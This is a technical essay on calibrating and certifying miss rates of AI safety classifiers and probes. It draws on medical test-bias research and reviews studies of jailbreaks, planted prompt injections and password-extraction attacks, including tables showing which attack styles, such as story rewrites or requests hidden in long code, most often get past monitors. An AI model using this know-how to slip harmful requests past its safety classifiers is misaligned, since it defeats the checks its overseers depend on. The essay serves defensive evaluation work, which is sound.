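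Sharma and colleagues tested for part of this problem by holding out 5,681 attack prompts that used methods not used to generate the training data. They report that classifiers that read requests did worse on these attacks than on familiar ones, though the gap was smaller for larger models. But classifiers that read replies did better on the held-out attacks, so examples that are new to a classifier can still be easy for it. They suggest two reasons for this result. The new methods changed the requests, so the replies were not necessarily unfamiliar. The held-out attacks were also more likely to make the model answer poorly, and the poor answers may have looked more suspicious.

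With both classifiers, the system refused more than 95% of the held-out attacks, compared with 14% without them. A miss rate of just under 5% on this set would still be a weak basis for a certificate. All 5,681 prompts targeted the same ten questions, so the set has far fewer independent examples than prompts. The choice of questions can also matter a great deal. In the human red-teaming, which used a different set of ten, only four reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

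Repeated testing also biases the miss rate downward. A developer who tries twenty versions of a classifier on one synthetic test and keeps the best will get a version that suits that test, even if none of the test's examples were used in training. If the developer then calibrates on the same examples, they no longer represent new examples, even ones from the same generator. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and say that regular human red-teaming must complement them. They also suggest adding training data more representative of production traffic.

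A model that grades the examples can also make the miss rate look too low by overlooking the same harmful exchanges as the classifier. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) gives a close medical parallel. Among 212 patients with severe coughs, 27 had whooping cough. A genetic test found 10 of the 27, a miss rate of 63%. Laboratory culture found only eight, and the genetic test was positive for five of those. Taking the culture as the truth would therefore have put the genetic test's miss rate at 37.5%.

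### Collected incidents

Incidents come from real traffic, but most enter the record because something detected them. Suppose an old filter misses 20% of harmful inputs, and the operator records 90% of the harmful inputs it flags but only 10% of those it misses. Out of 1,000 harmful inputs, the record contains 720 the filter flagged and 20 it missed, so the filter's miss rate in the record is 20/740, or 2.7%.

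The operator presumably wants to calibrate a new classifier, and the bias carries over only if the new classifier tends to miss the same inputs as the old filter. Suppose it misses 5% of what the old filter flagged and 40% of what the old filter missed. Its true miss rate is 12%, but its miss rate on the incident record is only 5.9%. If it missed 12% of both groups, its miss rate on the record would also be 12%. The record is likely to understate the miss rate of a classifier trained on the old filter's flags, since that classifier has learned to detect the same things.

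User reports reveal some missed cases, but how many depends on the harm. Someone whose assistant obeyed an instruction planted in an email may notice and complain, while someone who got the help they wanted with a weapon has no reason to report it. Missed cases of that kind of misuse will mostly come to light through investigations or by accident.

An incident record can also overstate the miss rate. Some operators keep careful files only on failures, because those are the cases they have to explain. If the operator in the example recorded 10% of flagged inputs and 50% of missed ones, the record would contain 80 flagged inputs and 100 missed ones, and the old filter's miss rate on it would be 56%. A new classifier with similar weaknesses, calibrated on this record, would get a very low threshold and a conservative certificate.

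### Spectrum bias and verification bias

Medical researchers have long known both effects. Sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is one minus the miss rate. *Spectrum bias* arises when the sick people in a study are not typical of those doctors will test. Kohn and colleagues explain that a study of the "sickest of the sick" will probably overestimate sensitivity, because severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease. The 95/5 mix of blatant and coded requests biases the miss rate downward in the same way.

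*Verification bias* arises when people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive examination, and the study includes only people who got it. Sick people who test negative then drop out of the study, as missed inputs drop out of an incident record. Kohn and colleagues give the example of pain in the lower right abdomen as a sign of appendicitis. In a study of 1,366 children, 96% of those with appendicitis had the pain, as did 95% of those without appendicitis. Every child in the study had had their appendix removed, and a child without the pain would rarely have had the operation. The 96% therefore reflects how surgeons choose their patients more than how often appendicitis causes the pain.

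Blood tests for prostate cancer have the same problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose result is above a cut-off, so little is known about cancer in the others. Researchers often fail to notice this problem, called verification bias, in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had unrecognised verification bias, and another of 112 studies in major journals, of which 54% had it.

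To measure spectrum bias, researchers compare two study designs. A case-control study recruits people known to have the disease separately from people known not to have it. The other design enrols everyone who comes to the clinic with suspicious symptoms, preferably consecutively, and determines afterwards who was sick. Curated harmful examples resemble the cases in a case-control study, and a random sample of traffic resembles the consecutive patients.

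*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated test performance about threefold. The measure was the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive test among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. It combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't translate directly into a miss rate. If the whole overstatement came from the sick patients, a test that really misses 15% of them would appear to miss 5.6%. If misses and false alarms contributed equally, it would appear to miss about 9%.

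Parker, Gómez Saez and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of including different study designs in meta-analyses*, examined 95 meta-analyses covering 976 studies. Those that mixed study designs had about three times the odds of reporting good accuracy of those that included only clinically relevant series of patients (odds ratio 3.07, 95% CI 1.16 to 8.11). The interval is wide, and the two groups of meta-analyses concerned different tests, which might account for some of the difference. A broader review, *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013), found consistent evidence that case-control designs and selective verification affect the results. The biases generally affected sensitivity, and therefore the miss rate, more than specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative).

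Comparisons within a single disease show how uneven the effect is. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pooled results for two kinds of antibody test:

| Antibody test | Miss rate in case-control studies | Miss rate in cohort and mixed designs |
|---|---|---|
| IgM | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| IgG | 5.0% | 5.7% |

The case-control studies gave less than half the miss rate of the other studies for IgM, but almost the same miss rate for IgG. Both comparisons involved the same disease, so a developer who knew the bias for one classifier could not assume the same bias for another.

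*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* provides only weak evidence against the bias. Test performance did not change materially when its researchers removed four studies with overt control groups. But those studies were unrepresentative because they had recruited healthy-looking controls, which should mainly affect false alarms. The remaining five studies also gave a miss rate anywhere from 8% to 41%, so a large change could easily have gone unnoticed.

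In one example from Kohn and colleagues, leaving out doubtful cases may have had a bigger effect than any of these. Emergency doctors used bedside ultrasound to look for blood clots in the deep veins. They missed no clots in two studies with 146 patients combined, but missed 30% of clots in a third study with 183 patients. The first two studies enrolled patients by convenience and may have excluded ambiguous scans, while the third enrolled patients consecutively and required the doctors to decide on ambiguous scans too. A developer who deletes synthetic prompts because their harmfulness is debatable could underestimate the classifier's miss rate in the same way.

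The medical evidence supports the expected directions of bias for synthetic examples and detected incidents, but the sizes of the biases don't transfer. A classifier for weapons questions has little in common with an antibody test, and the medical figures vary from almost no effect to a factor of two or more. Medical AI is the closest comparison, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* reports the concern that case-control validation may inflate an algorithm's performance, because real patients have other illnesses and conditions that imitate the disease.

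The analogy fails for red-teaming because a disease does not change its symptoms in response to a test. Medicine has no equivalent of a prompt that somebody has reworked twenty times to get past a particular classifier. The sickest patients are also usually the easiest to diagnose, whereas people with the most dangerous intentions may take the most trouble to hide them. A collection of only the gravest incidents might therefore have lower scores than ordinary harmful traffic, and give a conservative certificate instead of the optimistic one expected from the medical analogy.

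### Combining sources

Developers usually pool examples from several sources, whose opposite biases may not cancel. Suppose a calibration set contains 179 synthetic prompts that all score above 0.8 and 20 fresh red-team prompts that all score below 0.6. For a certified miss rate of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, which falls in the middle of the red-team scores. The classifier will miss about 48% of new inputs like the red-team prompts and almost none like the synthetic ones. The true miss rate is just under 5% if a tenth of real harmful inputs resemble the red-team prompts, but 14% if three-tenths do.

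Separate miss rates for each source are often more informative than one combined rate. Kohn and colleagues note that a biased study can still be useful when the direction of its bias is known. Their example is a study of X-rays for detecting faults in shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The study's design should have made the X-rays look better than they were, but they still missed too many faults, so it was safe to conclude that a normal X-ray can't rule out a fault. Likewise, if a classifier misses 15% of the incidents that an earlier version of it detected, it very probably misses more than 15% of real harmful inputs. A low miss rate on the same incidents would be much weaker evidence. For red-team prompts written against the current classifier, a low miss rate is the informative result, provided that real attackers are no more capable than the red team.

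| Source of the calibration examples | Likely direction of the certificate | Observation that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Final prompts from red-teamers attacking the current classifier | Conservative | Outside experts or real attackers produce many prompts that score below most of the red team's |
| Red-team prompts written against an older system, or known templates | Too optimistic | Most real harmful requests turn out to be blunt, and the old prompts still score lower than they do |
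| Synthetic prompts generated from a list of rules | Too optimistic | The set has a larger share of coded requests than real traffic, and the classifier misses them at least as often as those that people write |
| Incidents that a filter detected | Too optimistic | Most of the recorded cases turn out to have got past the filter and come to light through complaints or investigations |
| Incidents recorded because the filter failed | Conservative | The new classifier catches nearly all of the recorded failures but misses many inputs that the old filter caught |

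## How far can the true miss rate exceed the certified one?

If a calibration set makes the miss rate look too low, the error may be a fraction of a percentage point, or it may be large enough to make the certificate worthless. Its size depends on how real and curated harmful inputs score near the threshold. For any fixed threshold t,

F_P(t) = F_Q(t) + [F_P(t) − F_Q(t)],

where F_P(t) and F_Q(t) are again the shares of real and curated harmful inputs that score below t. The equation is trivially true, but it separates what calibration controls from what it doesn't. If the calibration examples are independent draws from Q, the average of F_Q(t) over calibration sets is at most α. The expected true miss rate is therefore at most α plus the average of the gap in brackets, which calibration does nothing to limit.

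A developer who wants 95% confidence in a single threshold can also add the gap to α. For at least 95% of calibration sets, F_Q(t) is at most α, so F_P(t) is at most α plus the gap.

### From the gap at the threshold to the distance between inputs

Calculating the gap between the true and certified miss rates requires knowing how often real harmful inputs score below the threshold. Published bounds therefore replace the gap with a larger quantity.

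Since the threshold could fall anywhere, the gap is at most the largest value of F_P(t) − F_Q(t) over all t, called the largest one-sided gap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is at least as large because it is the largest difference in either direction. The total variation distance between the scores is at least as large as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance because it compares the probabilities of every event, such as a score between 0.2 and 0.3, and not only of scores below t. Total variation between the inputs themselves is the largest of all, as with the English and Portuguese prompts earlier.

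Suppose curated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real harmful inputs are 40% more common than curated ones at scores from 0 to 0.25 and from 0.5 to 0.75, and 40% less common in the other two quarters. The real inputs are again in Portuguese and the curated ones in English. For a certified miss rate of 5%, the threshold is about 0.05, and the limits on the true miss rate are these:

| Quantity added to the certified 5% | Size in the example | Limit on the true miss rate |
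|---|---|---|
| Gap at the threshold | 2 points | 7% (the true value) |
| Largest one-sided gap | 10 points | 15% |
| Total variation between scores | 20 points | 25% |
| Total variation between inputs | 100 points | None |

*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) criticizes total variation for ignoring where the two score distributions differ. If the quarters in the example were swapped, so that real inputs were 40% rarer at the lowest scores, the true miss rate would be 3% and the largest one-sided gap would be zero, but total variation would still be 0.2.

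Xu and colleagues propose the Wasserstein distance W, which measures how far scores have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound on the gap is √(2LW), where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. In the example, W is 0.05 and L is 1, so the bound is 32 points, which is even looser than the total variation bound. The square root makes the bound a poor choice for small miss rates, although they mainly wanted a quantity they could reduce by training the model.

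*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) starts from the gap at the threshold, then averages it over all target error rates from 0 to 1. An operator uses only one target, and the gap there can be much larger than the average. Suppose real harmful inputs score like curated ones, except that the lowest-scoring fifth scores below every curated example. The average gap is 2 percentage points, but the gap at a 1% target is 19 points.

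### Bounds for non-exchangeable data

Barber and colleagues proved the additive bound that later work cites most often. It holds for any kind of dependence among the examples, so it covers families of similar prompts and gradual changes in traffic. The proof compares the list of n+1 scores with the same list after swapping the new score with one of the calibration scores. A swap leaves the joint distribution unchanged if the scores are exchangeable. In general, the expected miss rate exceeds the target by at most 1/(n+1) times the sum, over the n possible swaps, of the total variation distance between the joint distributions before and after the swap.

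Swapping a real score with a curated one changes two entries in the list. If the examples are independent and the distributions of real and curated scores are a distance d apart, the lists before and after the swap can be up to 2d − d² apart. With d = 0.2 and 199 calibration examples, the bound allows the true miss rate to exceed the certified one by about 36 percentage points.

Paul and Kuchibhotla replace this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, provided that the calibration scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution and the new score is independent of them. They can do this because the threshold depends only on the calibration scores, so only the new input's chance of scoring below that threshold matters (see the opening equation). In the example with four quarters, the limit falls from about 41% to 15%.

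Total variation can reach its maximum of 1 even when the largest gap between the cumulative shares is close to zero. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer rounds the calibration scores to two decimals while the live classifier uses full precision. A live score almost never equals a rounded one, so total variation is 1, but the cumulative shares differ by at most half a percentage point. Paul and Kuchibhotla give a similar example, in which the older bound on lost coverage approaches 200% while theirs shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows.

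When a developer pools a fixed number of prompts from each of several sources, the scores don't all come from one distribution. Paul and Kuchibhotla analyse a stricter rule for independent scores like these. With 199 scores and a 5% target, it sets the threshold at the sixth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. Under this rule, the expected miss rate is at most 5% plus three times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the distribution of real scores and the average distribution of the calibration scores.

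Barber and colleagues' experiments with real data show how much a biased source can raise the miss rate. They predicted how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in US counties, using intervals designed to miss the true value 10% of the time. When they used least-squares regression and data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to make predictions for the other 1,957, the intervals missed 25.7% of the time. On electricity records in time order, intervals with the same 10% target missed 14.8% of the time, but this fell to 10.1% after the researchers shuffled the records.

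*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies risk control for language models' calls to software tools, reports that, as expected, violations of the risk limit increased with the measured total variation distance when the thresholds stayed fixed.

### Strict targets

An additive bound is least useful when the target is strict. With a 1% target and a distance of 0.2, it certifies only that the miss rate is at most 21%. Tightening the target to 0.1% lowers that limit to 20.1% but causes many more false alarms. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that the added term can be a substantial increase when the target is very low.

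The 21% bound is the tightest possible if the developer knows only the distance. Replacing the highest-scoring fifth of curated examples with inputs that score 0 produces a distribution that differs from the original by exactly 0.2 in both total variation and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A threshold that misses 1% of the curated examples misses 21% of the examples in this new distribution.

To certify a miss rate of even 2% with a 1% target, the developer would need to know that the largest one-sided gap is at most 0.01. Establishing this at 95% confidence would take about 15,000 real harmful inputs under the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample's cumulative distribution strays from the true one. That many would be needed even if the curated scores were known perfectly and the two distributions appeared identical.

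### A limit on the likelihood ratio

A multiplicative bound shrinks along with the target. Suppose no harmful input is more than Γ times as likely under P as under Q. Any group of inputs is then at most Γ times as common in real harmful traffic as in the calibration source. This includes the group that scores below the threshold, so

F_P(t) ≤ Γ × F_Q(t).

Averaged over calibration sets, the true miss rate is at most Γα. With Γ = 5 and α = 1%, the limit is 5%.

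For the same traffic, an additive bound can be almost useless. Suppose real attackers send only certain kinds of request that make up a fifth of the curated source, in the same proportions as in the source. These requests are five times as common in real traffic as in the source, so Γ is 5. The total variation distance is 0.8, and adding that to the certified rate of 1% gives a limit of 81%.

The multiplicative bound is the lower of the two when (Γ−1)α is less than the distance, where α is the target. If the distance is 0.2, this holds for any Γ below 21 at a 1% target, but only for Γ below 3 at a 10% target.

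For collected incidents, Γ depends on how much the chance of collection varies between cases. The likelihood ratio for an input x is c/e(x), the average chance of collection divided by the chance for that input. In the earlier example of blunt and veiled requests, the average chance was 2.8% and the chance for a veiled request was 1%, so veiled requests were 2.8 times as common in real traffic as in the set. A miss rate of 4.6% on the set therefore implies a true miss rate of at most 12.8%. The bound is higher than the actual rate of 9.2% because it allows for every missed request being veiled.

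The calculation is less certain for synthetic prompts. In the earlier example, 20% of real harmful requests and 5% of synthetic ones were coded, so the ratio for coded requests as a group was 4. But people may write some types of coded request that the generator rarely produces, and the ratio for those types would be higher. Sorting requests into broad categories will therefore usually understate Γ.

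Some calibration sets consist mostly of real harmful inputs but contain a share ε of examples from elsewhere. Barber and colleagues show that if the real inputs are a random sample, the expected true miss rate is at most α/(1−ε), whatever the other examples are. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) gives a short proof. A new draw from the mixed source is a real input with probability 1−ε, so its chance of being missed is at least 1−ε times the expected true miss rate. Calibration keeps that chance at or below α, so dividing by 1−ε gives the bound. With ε = 20% and α = 1%, the limit is 1.25%, compared with 21% from the additive bound.

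That result doesn't help a developer who has only curated examples and must assume a value for Γ. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (2021) uses conformal prediction with lower and upper limits on an unknown likelihood ratio, and lets those limits vary by input. A safety team could likewise allow a higher ratio for veiled requests than for blunt ones.

The team can also work backwards from the highest miss rate the operator can accept. If the certified rate is 1% and the operator can accept 3%, the bound is sufficient as long as Γ is at most 3. The team can then ask whether any kind of request that the classifier tends to miss might be more than three times as common in real traffic as in its calibration source. If so, the team could choose a stricter threshold to compensate.

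### Kinds of harm missing from the calibration source

The multiplicative bound fails if real attackers send an input that the calibration source would never produce. Such an input has positive probability under P and zero under Q, so its likelihood ratio is infinite, even if it makes up only one in a million harmful inputs.

A kind of request that is missing from the sample only by chance is less of a problem. If a red team uses a certain trick in 0.5% of its prompts, 37% of its sets of 199 independent prompts will contain no example of it. The likelihood ratio is still finite, and the Γα bound already allows for those sets because it averages over all the sets the red team could have produced.

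For kinds that are truly absent, it is better to treat their share of real harm separately. Let η be that share, and suppose that all other real harmful inputs match the calibration source. The classifier might miss every input of an absent kind, so the ceiling on the expected true miss rate is

(1−η)α + η.

With η = 5% and α = 1%, the true miss rate can be as high as 0.95% + 5%, or 5.95%. With η = 0.1% and the same α, it can only reach about 1.1%, even though Γ is infinite in both cases.

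The ceiling never falls below η, however strict the calibration target. In the first example, tightening the target from 1% to 0.1% lowers the ceiling only from 5.95% to about 5.1%. To lower it much further, the developer has to reduce η by finding some of the missing kinds and adding them to the calibration source.

If the other inputs don't match perfectly either, but are at most Γ times as likely in real traffic as in the calibration source, the true miss rate is at most (1−η)Γα + η. With Γ = 5, η = 5% and α = 1%, this bound is 9.75%. The first term contributes 4.75 percentage points and the second contributes 5, but lowering the target α would reduce only the first.

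The true miss rate may be much lower than the ceiling, because classifiers often catch kinds of harm they were never calibrated on. If the classifier in the first example misses 30% of the absent kinds instead of all of them, its true miss rate is at most 2.45%. In the English and Portuguese example, no Portuguese prompt appears in the curated source, so η is 100% and the ceiling is useless. But no score is more than 1.4 times as likely among the Portuguese prompts as among the English ones, so applying the multiplicative bound to scores instead of inputs gives 7%, which equals the true miss rate.

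But a developer without real examples can't count on such favourable scores. Barber and colleagues note that if new cases are nothing like the old data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Ten held-out families of toxins

*CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) gives a worked example of the additive bound. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous proteins. Hasan built a classifier that scores each protein's public database record, then tested it on toxins from taxonomic families absent from both training and calibration. The data were 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins.

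For each of ten families, Hasan set a threshold with a 5% target, using 51 to 58 toxins from outside the family. The classifier then scored the 5 to 29 toxins in the held-out family. It missed none in any family and raised only one false alarm across all the tests. The estimated total variation distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44, so the certified ceilings ranged from 24% to 49%.

The lack of misses is encouraging, but the test sets are small. A classifier that misses 40% of a family's toxins would still catch five out of five about 8% of the time. The last column of this table gives the highest miss rate compatible with zero misses at 95% confidence, for five of the ten families:

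| Held-out family | Toxins tested | Estimated distance | Certified ceiling | 95% upper limit from zero misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pit vipers | 29 | 0.193 | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| Cone snails | 22 | 0.295 | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| Tarantulas | 13 | 0.359 | 40.9% | 20.6% |
| True vipers | 9 | 0.411 | 46.1% | 28.3% |
| Wolf spiders | 5 | 0.444 | 49.4% | 45.1% |

In all ten families, the confidence limit from counting misses is lower than the certified ceiling. The comparison isn't exact, because the confidence limit is for one threshold and the ceiling is supposed to apply to an average over calibration sets. But Hasan needed scores from the held-out family to estimate the distance, and anyone with those scores can count the misses directly.

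There were no misses among the 138 toxins in the ten families, so the pooled upper limit on the miss rate is about 2%. That limit would be reasonable if the toxins were independent draws from the hazards a company will meet, but toxins in the same family resemble each other. For a claim about new families, the sample size is ten, and even if those ten were a random sample, the result would be compatible with misses in up to 26% of families.

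A more basic weakness is that the ceilings rely on an estimated distance. The formula α + TV is valid if the calibration toxins are independent draws from one distribution and TV is the true distance between the distributions of toxin scores. Hasan estimated this distance from histograms with 50 bins, and acknowledges that the estimate is "not an upper bound". A histogram can understate the distance because it hides differences within a bin, or overstate it because small samples differ by chance. The wolf-spider test had 15 scores, from 5 toxins and 10 harmless proteins. If 15 scores come from a distribution spread evenly over ten bins, their histogram will on average be about 0.32 away from that distribution.

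The published distances also seem to be calculated from toxins and harmless proteins pooled together. One family has 57 calibration toxins and 8 test toxins, so a distance between their histograms would have to be a multiple of 1/456. Hasan reports 0.367 for this family, but the nearest multiples round to 0.366 and 0.368. Three other families fail the same check. A miss rate depends only on the toxins, which make up about a third of each set. If the harmless proteins had the same score distribution in the calibration and test sets, the distance between toxin scores could be about three times the pooled distance. For the pit vipers, that would be 0.58 instead of 0.19.

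Larger samples would make the estimate more accurate, but a guarantee would still require further assumptions. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that no useful upper confidence limit on total variation exists for continuous distributions without assumptions about their shape. Samples from two such distributions almost never contain the same value, even if the distributions are identical. The data therefore can't rule out that the distributions have no values in common, which would make the distance 1. The result holds for samples of any size, including samples of single numbers such as scores.

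Lower limits are easier, since a clear difference in the share of scores below 0.5 shows that two distributions differ. Hore and Barber also obtain valid upper limits after adding the same random noise to both sets of values. Such a limit would apply to a classifier that added that noise to every score before applying the threshold. For an ordinary classifier, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a better choice because it has a valid upper limit, but that limit would be very high for samples as small as Hasan's. With 51 calibration toxins and 29 test toxins, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality adds 48 percentage points to the measured distance.

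It is also unclear how hard the test was. Hasan defined a toxin as a protein whose database record lists a particular keyword. If that keyword was still in the records that the classifier scored, the absence of misses shows little about hazards that nobody has labelled. Hasan acknowledges that the instructions to the classifier's language models named some toxins from the database, which may have revealed a held-out family.

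*CRC-Screen* concludes that the main obstacle to certifying low miss rates is too little calibration data, and that a 0.1% target would take at least 999 toxins instead of about 55. This is correct for hazards like those in the calibration set, but not for a new family, where Hasan's distances would still give ceilings on the true miss rate of 19% to 45% with a 0.1% target.

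## What do experiments that hold out a whole source show?

A developer with harmful examples from several sources can measure how well a threshold transfers to a new source. The developer trains the classifier and sets the threshold on every source but one, counts the misses on the source left out, and repeats this for each source in turn. Hasan's test on ten families of toxins followed this design. For comparison, the developer pools the examples and splits them at random, so that every source contributes to both halves. The difference between the two miss rates is how much the miss rate rises when the source is unfamiliar.

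A fair test keeps the source out of both training and calibration, because real harmful inputs will not have been used in either. Extra misses can then have two causes. The classifier may be worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones in the new source, or it may still tell them apart but give both lower scores, which leaves the threshold too high. The certificate fails in both cases, but only in the second would lowering the threshold fix the problem without causing many more false alarms.

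The full design requires a separate classifier for each source. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) instead set aside nine datasets once. They contained 10,327 benign prompts but only 376 malicious ones. With 376 examples, a miss rate of around 10% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. But a pooled miss rate can hide a dataset on which the classifier misses nearly every malicious prompt.

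### Eighteen collections of prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind on prompt attacks. Fomin combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include direct requests for harmful help, jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or tool outputs, and attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. The harmless ones include ordinary questions and emails from Enron. After merging two similar datasets, Fomin left out each of the remaining 17 in turn. The main classifier was a linear probe on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model.

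Fomin's main measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The area was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets left out, so the share of pairs that the classifier ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On the official test sets that came with some of the datasets, the area was 0.997, so testing on them would not have revealed the drop.

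The drop was 8.4 points for Llama, 8.0 for the larger Gemma-3-27B, and 15.4 and 16.5 for two small Qwen models. All four had scored above 0.99 on random splits, so a developer could not have predicted from those scores which model would transfer badly.

Fomin also compared accuracy on the six datasets that have official test sets:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
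|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

### From ROC area and accuracy to misses

Neither measure gives the miss rate at a fixed threshold. Suppose a classifier scores all familiar harmful inputs between 0.6 and 0.9 and all harmless inputs below 0.4, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.61. Harmful inputs from a new source score between 0.45 and 0.55. They still score higher than every harmless input, so the ROC area is 1, but they all fall below the threshold, so the classifier misses them. The ROC area can also fall while the miss rate stays the same, if only the harmless inputs in a new source score higher than usual.

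Fomin's results suggest such shifts in score. The best threshold was 0.01 for two of the datasets and 0.73 for another.

Accuracy combines misses with false alarms. When Jayavibhav was left out of training, the classifier got 30.9% of its prompts wrong, so its miss rate there could be anywhere from zero, if every error was a false alarm, to 62%, if every error was a miss. The table gives a miss rate only for Mosscap, where every prompt is malicious. Leaving Mosscap out raised the miss rate from 0.5% to 20.6%, a factor of about forty. The two figures come from different samples of Mosscap, but both samples are large. All the errors on Enron were false alarms.

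Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so their miss rates follow directly from Fomin's accuracy figures. These are the results at a threshold of 0.5 for the main classifier and for a probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, with each dataset left out of training:

| Dataset | Kind of attack | Miss rate, Llama 8B | Miss rate, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool outputs | 1.1% | 35.2% |
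| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 20.6% | 5.4% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 28.6% | 38.5% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 44.2% | 22.5% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 57.2% | 48.3% |

The average over the six datasets is 27% for the small model and 25% for the large one, but the two models differ in which datasets they find hardest. InjecAgent was the easiest for the small model and one of the hardest for the large one. A probe on the smallest Qwen model missed every InjecAgent prompt. Even for the 8B model, reading the activity a few tokens later raised the miss rate on LLMail from 28.6% to 70.9% and lowered it on HarmBench from 57.2% to 35.0%. A developer therefore can't take the size of the mismatch from somebody else's experiment, even one that used the same datasets.

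Fomin did not calibrate the threshold to a target miss rate, so these results don't measure how far misses would exceed a certified rate. At a threshold of 0.5, the main classifier raised false alarms on 6.8% of prompts from the harmless datasets. It made few errors on familiar datasets at that threshold, and probably missed fewer than 5% of their malicious prompts. If so, a developer who calibrated on those datasets to a 5% miss rate would have chosen a higher threshold, which would have produced fewer false alarms but even more misses on the dataset left out.

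### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

One possible reason for the gap is that a classifier can learn what each dataset looks like. In 11 of the 17 datasets every prompt has the same label, so recognising the dataset is enough to label its prompts correctly. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activity instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

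The Mosscap prompts show how easy this can be. Fomin placed the same instructions, with the same secret password, before every one. A classifier trained on some of these prompts could recognise the rest from the instructions alone, which may be much of the reason the miss rate was only 0.5%.

Recognition of single-label datasets can't fully explain the gap, which also appears in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt and averaged 12.5 points in five of them. Fomin also classed 14 of the 50 most influential features as shortcuts because they lost most of their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. Removing all 14 changed the ROC area by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

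Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. Deleting 22 shortcut features in Gemma helped most, with a gain of 0.7 points. Training the classifier so that its internal features did not reveal the dataset gained 0.4 points, but the results were unstable. Giving small datasets more weight, balancing the kinds of attack, and balancing malicious and benign prompts gained nothing or made things slightly worse.

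The worst remedy was removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best predicted the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail but fell by 34 on InjecAgent, for an overall loss of 1.75. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also seems to help identify an attack, which would make the two hard to separate.

The result also depends on what counts as a source. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, so a classifier tested on one can still learn from the other. When Fomin left out every dataset in that category, the average miss rate on the two rose from 29% to 55%. A developer who splits one red-team project into five parts and leaves out one at a time will probably find a misleadingly small gap.

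### One threshold, five kinds of attack

Google DeepMind's work on probes for its Gemini models is closer to what happens when a threshold leaves the source that set it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe classifiers for requests for help with cyberattacks. The only attacks in the data that set the threshold were short prompts selected and labelled by security experts. The researchers then applied the same threshold to new short attacks and four other kinds:

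| Kind of attack | In the training data? | Miss rate, selected probe | Miss rate, ordinary attention probe | Miss rate, Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expert-selected prompts | Yes | 8.6% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Requests inserted into long computer code | No | 3.0% | 87.9% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | Yes | 26.3% | 35.9% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | No | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
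| Attacks rewritten as stories by a language model | No | 42.5% | 43.4% | 20.7% |

The known jailbreaks and the stories both started from the short attacks, so the differences come mostly from the wording. The jailbreak templates made the requests easier for the probe to catch, while the stories made them about five times as likely to get through. A developer who certified a miss rate of about 9% on the short attacks would be far too pessimistic about one and far too optimistic about the other. (Kramár and colleagues used a second model to check that the stories still drew harmful answers, though they suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor results.)

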